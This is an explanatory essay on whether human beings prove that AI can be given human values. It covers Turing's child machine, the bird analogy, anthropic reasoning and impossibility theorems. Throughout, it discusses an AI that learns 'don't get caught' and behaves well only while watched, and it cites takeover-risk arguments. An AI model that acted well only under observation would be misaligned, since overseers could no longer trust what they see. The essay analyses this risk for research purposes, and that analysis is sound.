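# What human beings prove about building AI with human values

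## The argument from human beings and four conclusions drawn from it

Alignment is the work of getting artificial intelligence (AI) systems to act on human values. One argument that this is possible is based on human beings. Human brains are learning systems made of ordinary matter, and most people come to care about others, so at least one kind of learning system can come to care about people. This is an existence proof, which shows that something is possible by giving an example of it.

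In steps, the argument runs:

1. Human brains are physical systems.
2. They learn. Much of what an adult brain does depends on what happened to it after birth.
3. Most of them come to hold human values.
4. So a physical learning system can hold human values.
5. So an artificial learning system could hold them too.

Beren Millidge, whose background is in neuroscience and machine learning, gave a short version of the argument in 2023. He called human values an existence proof, since they show that a generally intelligent agent can reach "some level of alignment to some code of 'moral' behaviour". Both uses of "some" are needed, because people live up to their moral codes imperfectly and the codes differ.

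The inference from brains to physical learning systems in general is safe, since one example is enough to show that something can exist. Extending it to artificial systems requires an assumption that the list leaves out, which is that whatever lets a brain care about things could also work in something people manufacture. Anyone who thinks that only living tissue can care about anything will reject that assumption.

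"Human values" here means what people care about for its own sake, including the welfare of others. The human case is interesting because of what people value, not merely because they have values. A machine that cared above all about the number of paper clips in the world (a stock example in this field) would also have values, and might hold them very firmly, but they would not be human values. The third step uses "most" because some people grow up with little concern for anyone else.

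### A child and a stolen biscuit

When parents punish a child for stealing a biscuit, the child may learn "don't steal" or "don't get caught stealing". The two lessons lead to different behaviour only when no parent is in the room, so nobody watching can tell which one the child has learned. The blogger Scott Alexander gave this example to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky in a 2022 conversation, later published as *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals* (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly a machine with the breadth of a human mind).

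Only the child who learned "don't steal" holds the value, because holding a value means being moved to act by it. The other child may know the rule just as well and could predict which acts would make the parents angry. That child needs the knowledge more, because staying out of trouble depends on it. Similarly, a chatbot that describes human morality in fine detail shows that it can state and predict what people value, but not that those values move it to act.

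Punishment teaches because brains come with a reward function, a rule that scores events as good or bad for the learner. Parents do not write this rule. As a reader pointed out in the comments under *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*, it is in the child's brain, and the parents' actions are only one of its inputs. If defiance feels good, the child may get that reward hundreds of times a day, while the parents can withhold dessert only once. An AI developer has one advantage over parents, because she writes the reward function herself.

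The child's reward function is innate, meaning that evolution put it in the genome. The child learns about biscuits, kitchens and these particular parents through within-lifetime learning, which is the learning a brain does from birth on.

Suppose the child is five and is punished for every theft, including the ones that seemed safe. Both "never steal" and "steal only when nobody will find out" fit this experience, the second because the child has so far misjudged when a theft would go unnoticed. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one generalisation over others that fit its experience equally well. People disagree about whether children's inductive bias comes from evolved social instincts or from general features of learning.

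Most current AI systems are neural networks, and these learn by gradient descent. A network is in effect a very large formula full of adjustable numbers, its parameters. The developer runs it on some examples, measures how far the outputs fall short, works out for each parameter which direction would shrink the error, moves all of them a small step that way, and repeats this a great many times. Writing $\theta$ for the parameters, $L(\theta)$ for the measured error and $\eta$ for the size of the step, each repetition is

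$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta)$$

where $\nabla L(\theta)$, the gradient, lists how steeply the error rises with each parameter. (When a developer trains with rewards, the error to shrink is roughly the reward that the system failed to get.)

The biscuit problem applies directly to training a network. Let $\theta_A$ be a setting of the parameters at which the network never steals, and $\theta_B$ one at which it steals only when the developer cannot see. She can measure error only on the cases she sees, and the two settings behave alike on those, so $L(\theta_A) = L(\theta_B)$ and the error does not favour either one. Which one training reaches depends on inductive bias, meaning the network's design, its initial parameters and the order of the examples. If training occasionally rewards an unnoticed theft, the problem is worse, because $\theta_B$ then has the lower error.

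### Four conclusions

The sentence "an AI could acquire human values, because people do" can mean at least four things, and people can easily switch from one meaning to another without noticing.

- The in-principle claim: some artificial learning system could acquire human values.
- The gradient-descent claim: a system trained by gradient descent could acquire them.
- The current-methods claim: present architectures (network designs) and training methods could produce such a system.
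- The budget claim: developers could do this reliably with the data, computing power, time and number of attempts that they will have.

Each claim is stronger than the one above it. If developers can reliably build an AI with human values within their budget using present methods, then present methods can produce one. Present methods rely on gradient descent, so gradient descent can produce one, and therefore such an artificial system is possible. The weaker claims do not imply the stronger ones, and the reverse inference could fail at each step.

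Even if the in-principle claim is true, the gradient-descent claim could be false, because the only machines that would ever come to care about people might be neuron-by-neuron copies of a brain or the product of something like natural selection over many generations. Or gradient descent might work, but only in a network with some brain-like component that nobody has designed yet, or under a reward function for sympathy that nobody knows how to write, in which case the current-methods claim would be false.

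The difference between the current-methods claim and the budget claim is perhaps the easiest to overlook. Imagine that present methods yield "don't steal" in one training run out of fifty and "don't get caught stealing" in the other forty-nine. The current-methods claim is then true. It is not much comfort to a developer who can pay for three runs and cannot tell the two outcomes apart by watching. The budget could run out in duller ways too. A method might need more recorded human experience than exists, or more computing power than anyone will own by the time the systems are in use. (Researchers measure a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation.)

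None of the premises of the numbered argument are about gradient descent or money, so anyone who wants to conclude more than the in-principle claim needs further evidence.

### Turing's child machine

The idea of using a human childhood as the pattern for a machine is about as old as the computer. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) asked how to get a computer to pass for a person in a written conversation. He first estimated how long it would take to write the program by hand. He guessed that the task would need about a billion digits of storage. At his own rate of a thousand digits a day, sixty people could perhaps write that much in fifty years, "if nothing went into the waste-paper basket", so he wanted a quicker method.

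Turing reasoned that an adult mind results from its initial state at birth, its education, and other experience that nobody would call education. He therefore suggested writing a program for a child's mind and then educating it. He compared the child's brain to a new notebook, with little mechanism and lots of blank sheets, and hoped there was so little mechanism that a programmer could reproduce it easily. Finding a good child machine would still take trial and error, which he compared to evolution. The machine's structure corresponds to hereditary material, changes in that structure to mutations, and the experimenter's judgment to natural selection. Turing expected the experimenter to be faster than evolution, because a person who traces a weakness to its cause can often think of a change that would fix it, whereas evolution depends on random changes.

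Turing's proposal already had two parts, a starting structure and an education. A year later, in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), he remarked that the "human analogy alone" suggested a process of education. He had also noticed that a teacher needs language as well as reward and punishment, because the information that reaches the pupil through rewards and punishments cannot exceed their number. A child who had to discover a poem by guessing, and was hit for every wrong guess, would be very sore by the end.

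Turing was trying to build intelligence, not to give a machine human values, but two of his remarks bear on values too. The first is about obedience. His machine does its homework when told to because its builder has arranged that, once the machine classes an order as well established, the action follows automatically. That link between accepting a statement and acting on it is close to what separates a child who holds a value from one who can only recite it, and in Turing's design the link comes from the builder, not from the education. The second remark is that learning amounts to a search for behaviour that will satisfy the teacher, and that a very large number of behaviours would probably do so. Turing welcomed this because it meant that a random search would work well. For values, it raises the biscuit problem again, because a pupil who learns "don't get caught stealing" also satisfies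 the teacher, and, as Turing also observed, the teacher will often know very little about what is going on inside the pupil.

Later writers have kept both innate instincts and upbringing but disagree about how much each matters. *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12. Two paths forward*, part of an online series about machines that would learn as brains do, says that appropriate innate social instincts plus appropriate life experience would give an AGI pro-social goals. It includes the instincts because upbringing alone has a poor record. People have raised wolves and chimpanzees from birth in affectionate human families, and the stories often end in serious injury. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell emphasizes upbringing. In Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* (2022), she argued that nobody could easily insert goals into a generally intelligent machine,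 and that its goals would more likely have to develop through a social and cultural upbringing. Her argument goes further than an existence proof because it treats the human case as a guide to the method.

### Possible, and possible in time

Some of the most pessimistic writers on AI accept the in-principle claim. Yudkowsky's essay *AGI Ruin* (2022) argues that AI much smarter than people will kill everyone on anything like the present course, but it also says that "none of this is about anything being impossible in principle". Yudkowsky thinks people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future with all the simple ideas that really work. He worries that they will have to succeed under time pressure and on the first attempt that matters, because a failure with a sufficiently powerful system would leave nobody to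 try again. He is therefore denying the budget claim. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Nate Soares, limits its thesis, as quoted in *IABIED Book Review*, to a superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques", which puts the current-methods claim in doubt as well.

Turing wrote that one could not expect to find a good child machine at the first attempt, so one would teach one machine, see how well it learned, and then try another. Much of the present disagreement is over whether developers of very capable systems will be able to work like that. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a researcher who left his AI safety job because he thinks current strategies will suffice, says developers will have that chance. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* (2026) quotes his reason for finding alignment easier than expected: "we can fail at it many times and still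 be OK". He expects progress to stay smooth enough that no single new model gives anyone a decisive advantage.

Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at the AI company Anthropic, is also optimistic, but with more reservations. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026) he wrote that the problem "increasingly looks solvable", citing the better behavior of successive models in tests during 2025. But he added that researchers were still working "on easy mode", while they could read and understand what the models produced, and that AI might soon speed up AI research so much that little time remained for the hard part. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) similarly describes alignment as improving as models become more capable, but too slowly to keep up with the rising stakes.

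Stuart Russell, a professor of AI, answers the two questions differently. He thinks safe, aligned AI is possible. But according to Transformer, he also thinks nobody will get it without regulation, because companies would have to make their systems "millions of times safer" to bring the risk down to the level people accept from nuclear reactors.

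## What a single known example can prove

Let $A(L, E)$ mean that a learner $L$ with an upbringing $E$ comes to hold human values. For a child, $E$ is a childhood, and for a neural network it is the whole of its training. Human beings show that

$$\exists L \, \exists E \; A(L, E)$$

or in words, that $A$ is true of at least one learner and at least one upbringing. A developer wants to know about $A(\ell, e)$, where $\ell$ is the network that she is able to build and $e$ is the training that she is able to give it. This does not follow. That somebody can hold their breath for ten minutes does not mean that the next person can.

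The inference from the human example can fail if either the brain or the upbringing changes. A reader asked Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who thinks the human example is very informative, about a snake with human-level intelligence that grows up in human society. Pope thinks the snake would probably learn to value very different things, because it would not have human reward circuitry. Few people on either side of the debate would expect even someone with a human brain to care much about others if that person had held all the power in the world since birth and had learned that destroying the opposition settles any conflict.

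In this notation, each of the four conclusions requires a premise that human beings do not supply.

| Conclusion | What has to be true | Missing premise |
|---|---|---|
| In-principle claim | $A(L,E)$ for some artificial $L$ | What makes a brain care could also work in something people manufacture |
| Gradient-descent claim | $A(L,E)$ for some $L$ trained by gradient descent | Small error-reducing steps can reach such a mind, beyond the mere existence of parameters that would encode one |
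| Current-methods claim | $A(L,E)$ for some $L$ and $E$ of the present kind | Present systems lack nothing essential that the brain has, such as a particular wiring or an innate reward function |
| Budget claim | $A(L,E)$ with high probability, in runs that developers can afford | A success rate, a price per run and a way to recognise success |

The budget claim also concerns probabilities. If each training run succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ independent runs is $1-(1-p)^n$. In the earlier example, one run in fifty succeeds and the developer can pay for three, so her chance of at least one success is about 6%. She would need 149 runs to raise it to 95%, and she would still have to find out which runs had succeeded.

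An example can of course make a claim more likely without proving it, and the size of that effect is easy to work out. Let $W$ be the weak claim that some physical learner can hold human values, and $S$ a stronger claim that implies it. Then

$$P(S \mid W) = \frac{P(S)}{P(W)}$$

Someone who gave $W$ a probability of 0.9 and $S$ a probability of 0.3 should raise $S$ to about 0.33 on learning that $W$ is true, but someone already certain of $W$ should not change their estimate of $S$. This is why pointing out that people exist does so little to persuade Yudkowsky, who never doubted it. To change his estimate, the human example would have to provide information beyond the fact that it exists.

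### What birds proved about flight

People often cite birds when arguing that machines can do what living things do. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who wrote that birds, bats and insects had shown that heavier-than-air flight was possible before people mastered it. He thought the existence of evolved intelligence should likewise make engineers very confident that they could match it "in short order".

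The example of birds does not support that last phrase. Someone who concluded from birds in 1500 that a flying machine was possible would have been right, but it took another four hundred years to build one. Birds also did not show how it would work, since aeroplanes do not flap their wings. Wilbur Wright did get a hint about control from watching birds, which he concluded roll by changing the angle of their wing tips. But he still had to find a way to do this with an artificial wing, and it came to him in his bicycle shop when he idly twisted a long cardboard box that had held an inner tube.

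The comparison helps optimists in other ways. How a trait arose in one lineage does not settle how else it could arise. Some people say that empathy evolved because it was useful to our ancestors, so it is naive to hope for anything similar in AI, which will not face the same selection pressures. Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, replied that by this reasoning planes could not fly, because nobody subjected them to evolutionary pressure for flight. Birds are also a poor guide to the upper limit of flight. No bird can lift a ton, but cargo planes can, using the same aerodynamics.

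Shulman and Bostrom identify the premise that the bird argument tends to leave out. Even if evolution found it fairly easy to produce intelligence, the argument also needs the premise that engineers will not find it extremely difficult. Support for that premise must come from outside the evolutionary argument, for instance from a high opinion of AI researchers. But someone with a high enough opinion of AI researchers does not need the evolutionary argument. Likewise, someone who trusts developers to solve whatever problems come up in giving AI human values does not need to cite children as an example.

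The optimists' case is also weaker because a failure to learn values is harder to see than a failure to fly. A machine that has learned "don't get caught stealing" instead of "don't steal" looks like a success for as long as somebody is watching.

### A real mind has a real history

In 2022 Turner and Pope argued that the human example offers more than a proof of possibility. Turner wrote up the argument, but it grew out of Pope's habit of asking how people manage a part of alignment that looks hard.

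Turner's main example was a well-known exercise: design a program that, given unlimited computing power, would turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Diamond is easy to define (carbon atoms, each bonded to four others), so the exercise avoids the difficulty of saying what people value. It isolates the problem of giving a machine a goal about the world rather than about its own sensor readings. Turner complained that researchers had gone straight from this exercise to detailed proposals about idealised mathematical agents, with very little evidence that the answer lay there. He compared them to a friend who hears that you have lost your phone and asks whether you have checked one exact latitude and longitude.

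Some people care about diamonds. A reader objected that nobody values them for their chemistry and that clever marketing created the demand. Turner answered that he had looked inward and found a weak attraction to diamonds, and that the argument works just as well with dogs or relatives. A person who loves a dog came to love it through a specific series of physical events in their brain. Even if nobody knows what those events were, they happened, so an explanation exists. Nothing similar guarantees that the problem about idealised agents has a neat solution.

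Turner also compares people to protein computers built by aliens. In the story, an alien visits and says that its species solved alignment some time ago. They built computers out of protein and trained them, perhaps with fairly crude rewards, such as a signal that fires when the sensors detect a certain carbohydrate. Some of the computers ended up with human values. The alien has forgotten the details and cannot promise that the method works for smarter systems, but it leaves behind a few billion of the trained computers for inspection. Turner says that many alignment researchers should then make it their top priority to find out how the aliens did it.

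Turner wants an explanation of how a value like niceness works. It would include the reward circuits that fired, the childhood experiences that set them off, and the concepts the child already had by then, since a child cannot come to value dogs before it can recognise one. "People are nice because evolution selected them to be nice" describes where niceness came from but not how it works. Turner could fill in only parts of the explanation himself, and a critic in the discussion said he had never seen one that complete for anything in human psychology.

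That remark points to the main weakness of the case. The argument establishes that an explanation exists, but nobody can guarantee that researchers will find it in time to use it. Another critic compared the idea to announcing that nuclear forces contain a great deal of energy, which is true but useless without a way to extract it. The reply was that physicists have tried very hard to extract that energy, while hardly anyone has tried to study people for this purpose. Turner allows that human value formation may be too hard to understand at present, in which case he would return to it after every major advance in machine learning.

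His claim is about where to look, not that alignment will probably work in something slightly smarter because it works tolerably well in people and dogs. The claim could be right even if the findings were discouraging. If people care about each other only because of some special feature of the brain that no network has, research on people would be the way to find that out. The existence of human beings leaves open all the missing premises in the table above, but knowing how people come to care about each other could show whether at least the one about present systems is true.

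### Billions of lives and one species

Pope added an argument about sample size. Pessimists also argue from human beings, but they look at evolution. Evolution selected humans for inclusive genetic fitness, roughly success at passing on copies of one's genes, yet humans use contraception. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* treats this as the one known case of a powerful optimiser training a general intelligence, and in that case the intelligence did not adopt the optimiser's goal.

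Pope replied that evolution never trained anyone's values directly. It shaped a genome that sets up a learning process and some reward circuitry, and these, together with an upbringing, produce the values. Someone who knew everything about a person's learning process, reward circuitry and upbringing would learn nothing more about that person's values from the history of the species. So Pope's argument favors studying how a human upbringing leads to human values. That process resembles the training of a network more closely than evolution does, and it has happened billions of times, with slightly different brains in different surroundings, while the species evolved only once.

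He also thinks that evolution could not have succeeded. Early humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so none of them could be more attached to it than others, and natural selection has nothing to work on where individuals do not vary. Overall, he guessed that about 60% of one's evidence on how training shapes values should come from human learning and about 4% from evolution. (He later said that he had moved a good deal of the weight to results from machine learning.)

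The billions need some discounting. If every pair among $n$ cases has correlation $\rho$, then for estimating an average they are worth only

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent cases. With a correlation of just 0.1, eight billion people are worth ten. How much this matters depends on what one wants to learn. Someone who wants to know how different childhoods affect a human brain has an enormous amount of data, because childhoods differ a lot. Someone who wants to know whether a learner with a very different design would come to care about people has something close to a single case, since all eight billion have nearly the same design. Pope grants that human learning covers only a tiny region of the possible minds, and answers that the evolutionary argument covers an even smaller one. As a reply to the pessimists this is fair, but it does not help much with the snake.

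Each of the billions of people who have lived was a separate attempt. Humanity could survive some of them turning out very badly, because until recently no single failure could do much harm outside its own village. A developer of a very powerful AI system may not have that protection.

### The target and the bullet hole

Human values are by definition the values people have, so it is hardly surprising that people have them. One critic compared the argument to painting a target around a bullet hole. Another compared it to a card trick in which the magician asks someone to pick a card, looks at it, and announces that it is exactly the card he wanted them to pick. His success needs no explanation. This critic said that observers likewise infer the brain's goal from human behaviour, then use the same behaviour to show that the brain achieved it.

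A defender answered that the study of brains and of machine learning provides other evidence. He suggested that an anthropologist living 100,000 years ago who understood the brain's innate rewards could have predicted that people would keep loving their children, sympathizing with their own group and wanting revenge. That may be so, but nobody has made such a prediction in advance and checked it.

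Describing the values without mentioning people is simpler. "Caring about the welfare of others for its own sake" is such a description, and it might have been true of no creature. Very clever octopuses, for example, might have felt quite differently than people do about mothers who die looking after their eggs. When the values are described this way, the statement that most people care about others is an ordinary factual claim, so the existence proof is not circular.

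Part of the objection still holds, because nobody picked human values beforehand and then built a brain to have them. If $A_V(L,E)$ means that the learner ends up with values $V$, the human case shows that $A_V(L,E)$ holds for some $V$, which happens to be ours. A developer has to choose $V$ first and then find an $L$ and an $E$ that produce it. Turner wants to be able to do this, so that he could build an AI that cares about diamonds, or change the process to get one that presses green buttons forever or one that has humane purposes. Parents come closest, because they often decide in advance to raise a kind child and often succeed, but they start with a child whose brain is already disposed to kindness.

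The critic with the card trick also questioned what counts as evidence of caring. Keeping promises and not killing people is useful to almost anybody, whatever they value, as long as others can retaliate. To find out what people value, one would have to watch them when nobody could impose consequences. Such situations are rare, and records of them are rarer, because a record could itself lead to consequences.

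### Cruel people and caring people

Clever, cruel people prove that a general intelligence can be cruel, just as kind people prove that it can be kind. This refutes the optimistic idea that intelligent minds are simply drawn to good values. The existence proof still holds, because some learners can come to care even if others do not. But cruel people are a warning that learners may not come to care reliably, which threatens the budget claim.

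In one online discussion, someone guessed that between 50% and 95% of people would refuse to press a button that killed everybody else in return for some large benefit. Someone else replied that this leaves between 5% and 50% who would press it. These figures are guesses, but even 5% is alarming when there are several systems. With twenty independent AIs, each with a 5% chance of pressing, the chance that at least one presses is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. Copies of a single network would not be independent, and would probably all refuse or all press. People may also refuse partly because living alone on a planet would be unpleasant, and an AI that does not need people would not have that reason.

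People vary, then, and measurably so. One participant in the thread under Turner and Pope's argument saw this as a reason for optimism. Each bit of selection halves the field, so picking the most caring person out of a thousand takes

$$\log_2 1000 \approx 9.97$$

bits, which is very little. If the causes of human caring were already at their limit, this participant argued, people would hardly differ in how much they care. Since they differ a great deal, there should be room to turn those causes up further.

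The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion does not follow from it. Exam marks can range from 20 to 100 without anyone being able to score 130. Picking the best of a group never produces anyone outside it, and stricter selection brings diminishing returns. If caring follows a bell curve, finding the most caring person in a thousand takes about 10 bits of selection, and that person is about 3.1 standard deviations above the average. Finding the most caring of eight billion people takes about 33 bits, more than three times as much selection, but that person is only about twice as far above the average, at 6.3 standard deviations. Variation is decent evidence that some of the causes of caring come in different strengths, but not evidence about what happens when one of them is stronger than it has ever been in a human being.

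Ten bits may also be a lot in practice. A developer who selects by trial and error would need a thousand finished systems and a test that can rank them. If the test has a correlation of 0.5 with real caring, a system that scores 3.1 standard deviations above average on the test will, on average, be only about 1.5 above average in caring. The top scorer may also be the system that understands the test best. The participant hoped to avoid this by learning what makes some people care more and building that in directly, so the argument still depends on finding the mechanism.

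### The planet one happens to live on

Everyone who asks how hard it is for intelligence to evolve lives on a planet where it did. Shulman and Bostrom call this an observation selection effect. Intelligence might arise on most planets with life, or on only one planet in $10^{1000}$. In both cases, every civilisation would find that evolution had produced its ancestors.

The right conclusion depends on how people should reason about their own existence, which philosophers disagree about. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), people should reason as if they were picked at random from all the observers in some reference class, such as all intelligent beings. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), they should also favour hypotheses in which more observers exist, other things being equal.

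Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the difference between SSA and SIA with a coin. God tosses it and creates ten people if it lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. Under SSA, heads and tails are equally likely until you see the number. Everyone would see such a number after heads but only 1% would after tails, so the probability of heads rises to 100/101. Under SIA, you start out thinking tails is a hundred times as likely, because it creates a hundred times as many people. Seeing the room number cancels this exactly, so heads and tails end up equally likely.

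Now take a billion planets with life and two hypotheses that seem equally likely at first. If intelligence is easy, it arises on one planet in ten, which makes 100 million civilisations. If it is hard, it arises on one in a million, which makes a thousand. Assume that all civilisations are the same size. With SSA, and intelligent beings as the reference class, every observer on either hypothesis lives on a planet where intelligence arose, so

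$$\frac{P(\text{easy} \mid \text{we exist})}{P(\text{hard} \mid \text{we exist})} = \frac{0.5 \times 1}{0.5 \times 1} = 1$$

and our existence provides no information about which is true. With SIA, each hypothesis gets a weight for the number of its observers:

$$\frac{P(\text{easy} \mid \text{we exist})}{P(\text{hard} \mid \text{we exist})} = \frac{0.5 \times 10^{8}}{0.5 \times 10^{3}} = 100{,}000$$

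The probability that intelligence is hard drops from one half to about one in 100,000, although the planets are the same in both calculations.

SIA is awkward to rely on, even though it seems to help anyone who argues from evolution. Shulman and Bostrom note that, under the one-in-$10^{1000}$ version of the hard hypothesis, a believer in SIA should bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence is not that hard, even if all the other evidence favoured the hard hypothesis by a trillion trillion to one. Such a believer must also be certain that the world contains infinitely many observers like us, provided they gave that idea a probability above zero to begin with.

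Those who prefer SSA can look at traits that evolved but weren't needed for human observers to exist. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like animal with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses developed memory and tool use independently of us. So did crows, whose line split from ours about 300 million years ago. A crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to fetch a bucket of food, without any training. In slides on the same subject, Shulman lists three possibilities this evidence leaves open. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily, there may be a hard step between crows and people, or the worm's nervous system may already have been a lucky design that was unusually easy to build on.

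Values need a separate calculation from intelligence, because a mind with no concern for others could also wonder how it came to exist. Suppose that either 90% of intelligent species come to care about others or only 1% do, and that the two hypotheses start with equal odds. If the reference class is all intelligent beings, finding that we care favours the first hypothesis by 90 to 1. SIA gives the same answer if both hypotheses predict the same number of intelligent species. But if the class includes only beings who care, perhaps because only creatures that cooperate develop astronomy, the odds stay even. So for values, even people who accept SSA can disagree about the result. Evidence from animals may help a little. Shulman and Bostrom cite a review that credits elephants with empathy, and the elephant lineage split from ours about 100 million years ago, although our common ancestor was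 a mammal and may already have looked after its young.

The selection effect doesn't weaken the in-principle claim, because human beings exist however lucky the Earth was. It doesn't weaken Pope's evidence from billions of lives either, because it concerns how the human genome came about, and most of the children born since then have come to care about others whether or not that genome was a fluke. A developer would need to know how rare the genome's contribution is if they had to find a substitute by trial and error, but not if they could copy it.

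## Impossibility proofs and the human counterexample

Suppose a mathematician proves that no learner in some class $C$, with an upbringing from some class $U$, can come to hold human values:

$$\forall L \in C \;\; \forall E \in U \;\; \neg A(L,E)$$

People learn, and most of them come to hold human values. So either the proof contains a mistake, or people fall outside one of the two classes. The same reasoning applies to any other human ability. Finding out why such a proof doesn't apply to people is worthwhile, because a developer may be able to give a machine the same advantage.

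The rule applies only if people do exactly what the proof rules out. Someone who is honest most of the time does not refute a proof that nobody can be perfectly honest. A proof may also be about how hard it is to find a suitable learner. A finished brain does not refute such a proof, because its existence does not show how hard it was to find.

### Wants and mistakes

A machine meant to help people has to find out what they want. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program tries to do this by observing people's behaviour and inferring the reward function that would explain it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that observation alone is not enough, however long the program watches.

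The difficulty is that people make mistakes. A man who eats a third slice of cake may want it, or he may want to stop and lack the self-control. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore describe a person by two unknowns. The reward function $R$ stands for what the person wants, and gives every action in every situation a number between −1 and 1. The planner $p$ turns those wants into behaviour, and contains all the person's good sense and all their biases. Together they produce the policy $\pi$, a complete list of what the person does in each situation:

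$$p(R) = \pi$$

The observer sees $\pi$ and needs to know $R$. For example, if a child is alone with a biscuit and doesn't take it, at least three explanations fit her behavior.

| Child | Value of leaving | Value of taking | How she chooses | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, with reward $R$ | 1 | 0 | Picks the highest value | Leaves it |
| Anti-rational, with reward $-R$ | −1 | 0 | Picks the lowest value | Leaves it |
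| No preferences | 0 | 0 | Leaves it whatever the values are | Leaves it |

In the earlier biscuit problem, a hidden camera would have settled which lesson the child had learned, but it would not help here. For any policy, we can define a reward function that gives 1 to the action the person takes in each situation and 0 to all the others, and build the same three explanations from it. These explanations agree about every situation that could ever arise. Behaviour alone does not exclude any reward function, because for every $R$ there is a planner that leads from $R$ to the observed policy, such as one that ignores $R$ and always produces that policy.

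A helper who doesn't know whether the child is rational or anti-rational still has to act. The rational child would be glad if someone put the biscuits away, while the anti-rational child would be better off if someone pressed one on her. Suppose the right action is worth 1 to the child and the wrong one is worth −1. Choosing wrongly then loses 2 compared with choosing correctly. Tossing a coin reduces the expected loss to 1, half the worst case. Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a theorem showing that no strategy can guarantee an expected loss below half the worst case.

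Scientists usually deal with too many explanations by preferring the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. One can measure the complexity $K$ of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Anyone who has a correct pair $(p, R)$ can compute the policy by applying one to the other, so the policy is at most slightly more complex than the pair. And anyone who has the policy can turn it into the "no preferences" explanation, written $(p_\pi, 0)$, with a few more lines of code. If each step adds at most $c$ to the length,

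$$K(p_\pi, 0) \;\le\; K(\pi) + c \;\le\; K(p,R) + 2c$$

for every pair that fits. So no explanation is much simpler than the one on which the child does what she does and wants nothing. The anti-rational explanation is nearly as simple as the rational one, because it takes only two extra minus signs.

The true explanation is probably more complicated than either of the degenerate ones, though Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this without proving it. Their main reason is that a true account of what someone wants has to include the exact size of their biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for various goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A preference for simplicity favours the wrong answer because a theory that separates wants from mistakes has to get such details right and the "no preferences"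 theory can leave them out.

### How people read each other

People nevertheless judge each other's wishes constantly and often agree. By the rule above, they must have something the theorem leaves out. Armstrong and Mindermann call it "normative assumptions", meaning shared beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour. Nobody could have learned these beliefs from observation alone.

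When a guest puts salt in her tea, the host concludes that she mistook it for sugar. He assumes that people mostly try to get what they want and that hardly anyone wants salty tea. He does not consider that she might have been trying to ruin the tea, or that she might have no preferences at all. Introspection also tells him more about his own wants than behaviour could, but he can use this knowledge to understand the guest only if he assumes that her mind is much like his. Some of these assumptions presumably come from the innate equipment that shapes human learning.

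Even between people, the assumptions can be too weak to identify a motive. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house of kings and tens. Bob can beat her only if he has the other two tens. Going by the cards, the chance of that is 1 in 990, but Bob is playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and trust the odds, or she may be in love with Bob, believe his confidence, and want to flatter him by letting him win a large pot. The two motives are exact opposites here, but both lead her to call.

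If Alice were a program, we could read her code to see whether it estimated Bob's hand from the cards or from his manner. We would learn more than her behaviour shows, but only if we knew what the program's variables stood for. Neural networks pose the same problem because their parameters have no labels.

A developer can also write an assumption into the machine. A common one is that people choose each action with a probability that rises with its value:

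$$P(a) \propto e^{R(a)}$$

This assumption rules out the anti-rational child and the child without preferences, but it has to be roughly right. If a man takes a biscuit on eight evenings out of ten, a machine that uses this formula will infer that taking one is worth $\ln(0.8/0.2) \approx 1.4$ more to him than leaving it. That is fine if he likes biscuits, but if he is trying to give them up, the machine has mistaken a bad habit for a preference, and observing more evenings will only make it more confident.

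Another way is to train the machine on writing in which people explain what someone wanted and where they went wrong, such as apologies, complaints and novels. What people say is also behaviour, so the developer still has to assume that they mostly mean it. The theorem does not rule this out, because the developer makes that assumption by choosing this training data.

The theorem does little to weaken any of the four claims about AI. It rules out one method, which is to watch people and prefer the simplest explanation of their behavior. It is also about finding out what people want, which a con artist can do well without caring about them. A child can become attached to her parents without first working out their reward functions, although she needs some idea of what they want in order to help them.

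### The search for a human-like program

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues claim to have proved that nobody can build a human-like mind by machine learning in any realistic amount of time. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has advantages no real engineer has. Her data are perfect examples of what people do in various situations, and she can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet.

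In the formal version, a situation $s$ is a string of $n$ bits and a behaviour is a string of $m$ bits. For each situation, some set $B_s$ of the possible behaviours $B$ counts as human-like. Dr. Ingenia can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of situations and behaviours. She must find a program $A$, no longer than some limit $K$, that behaves in a human-like way often enough. Let $q_A$ be the probability that it does so in a randomly drawn situation, and let $q_0 = |B_s|/|B|$ be the success rate of a program that picks behaviours at random. The requirement is

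$$q_A \ge q_0 + \epsilon(n)$$

so she only has to beat chance by a small margin $\epsilon(n)$. She does not have to succeed every time either, but only with some probability $\delta(n)$. Both numbers may shrink as situations become more complex, though no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of $n$.

Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning. They prove that it is intractable, meaning that the number of steps needed to solve it grows faster than any fixed power of $n$. For $n = 100$, a method that takes $n^3$ steps needs a million, while one that takes $2^n$ steps needs about $10^{30}$.

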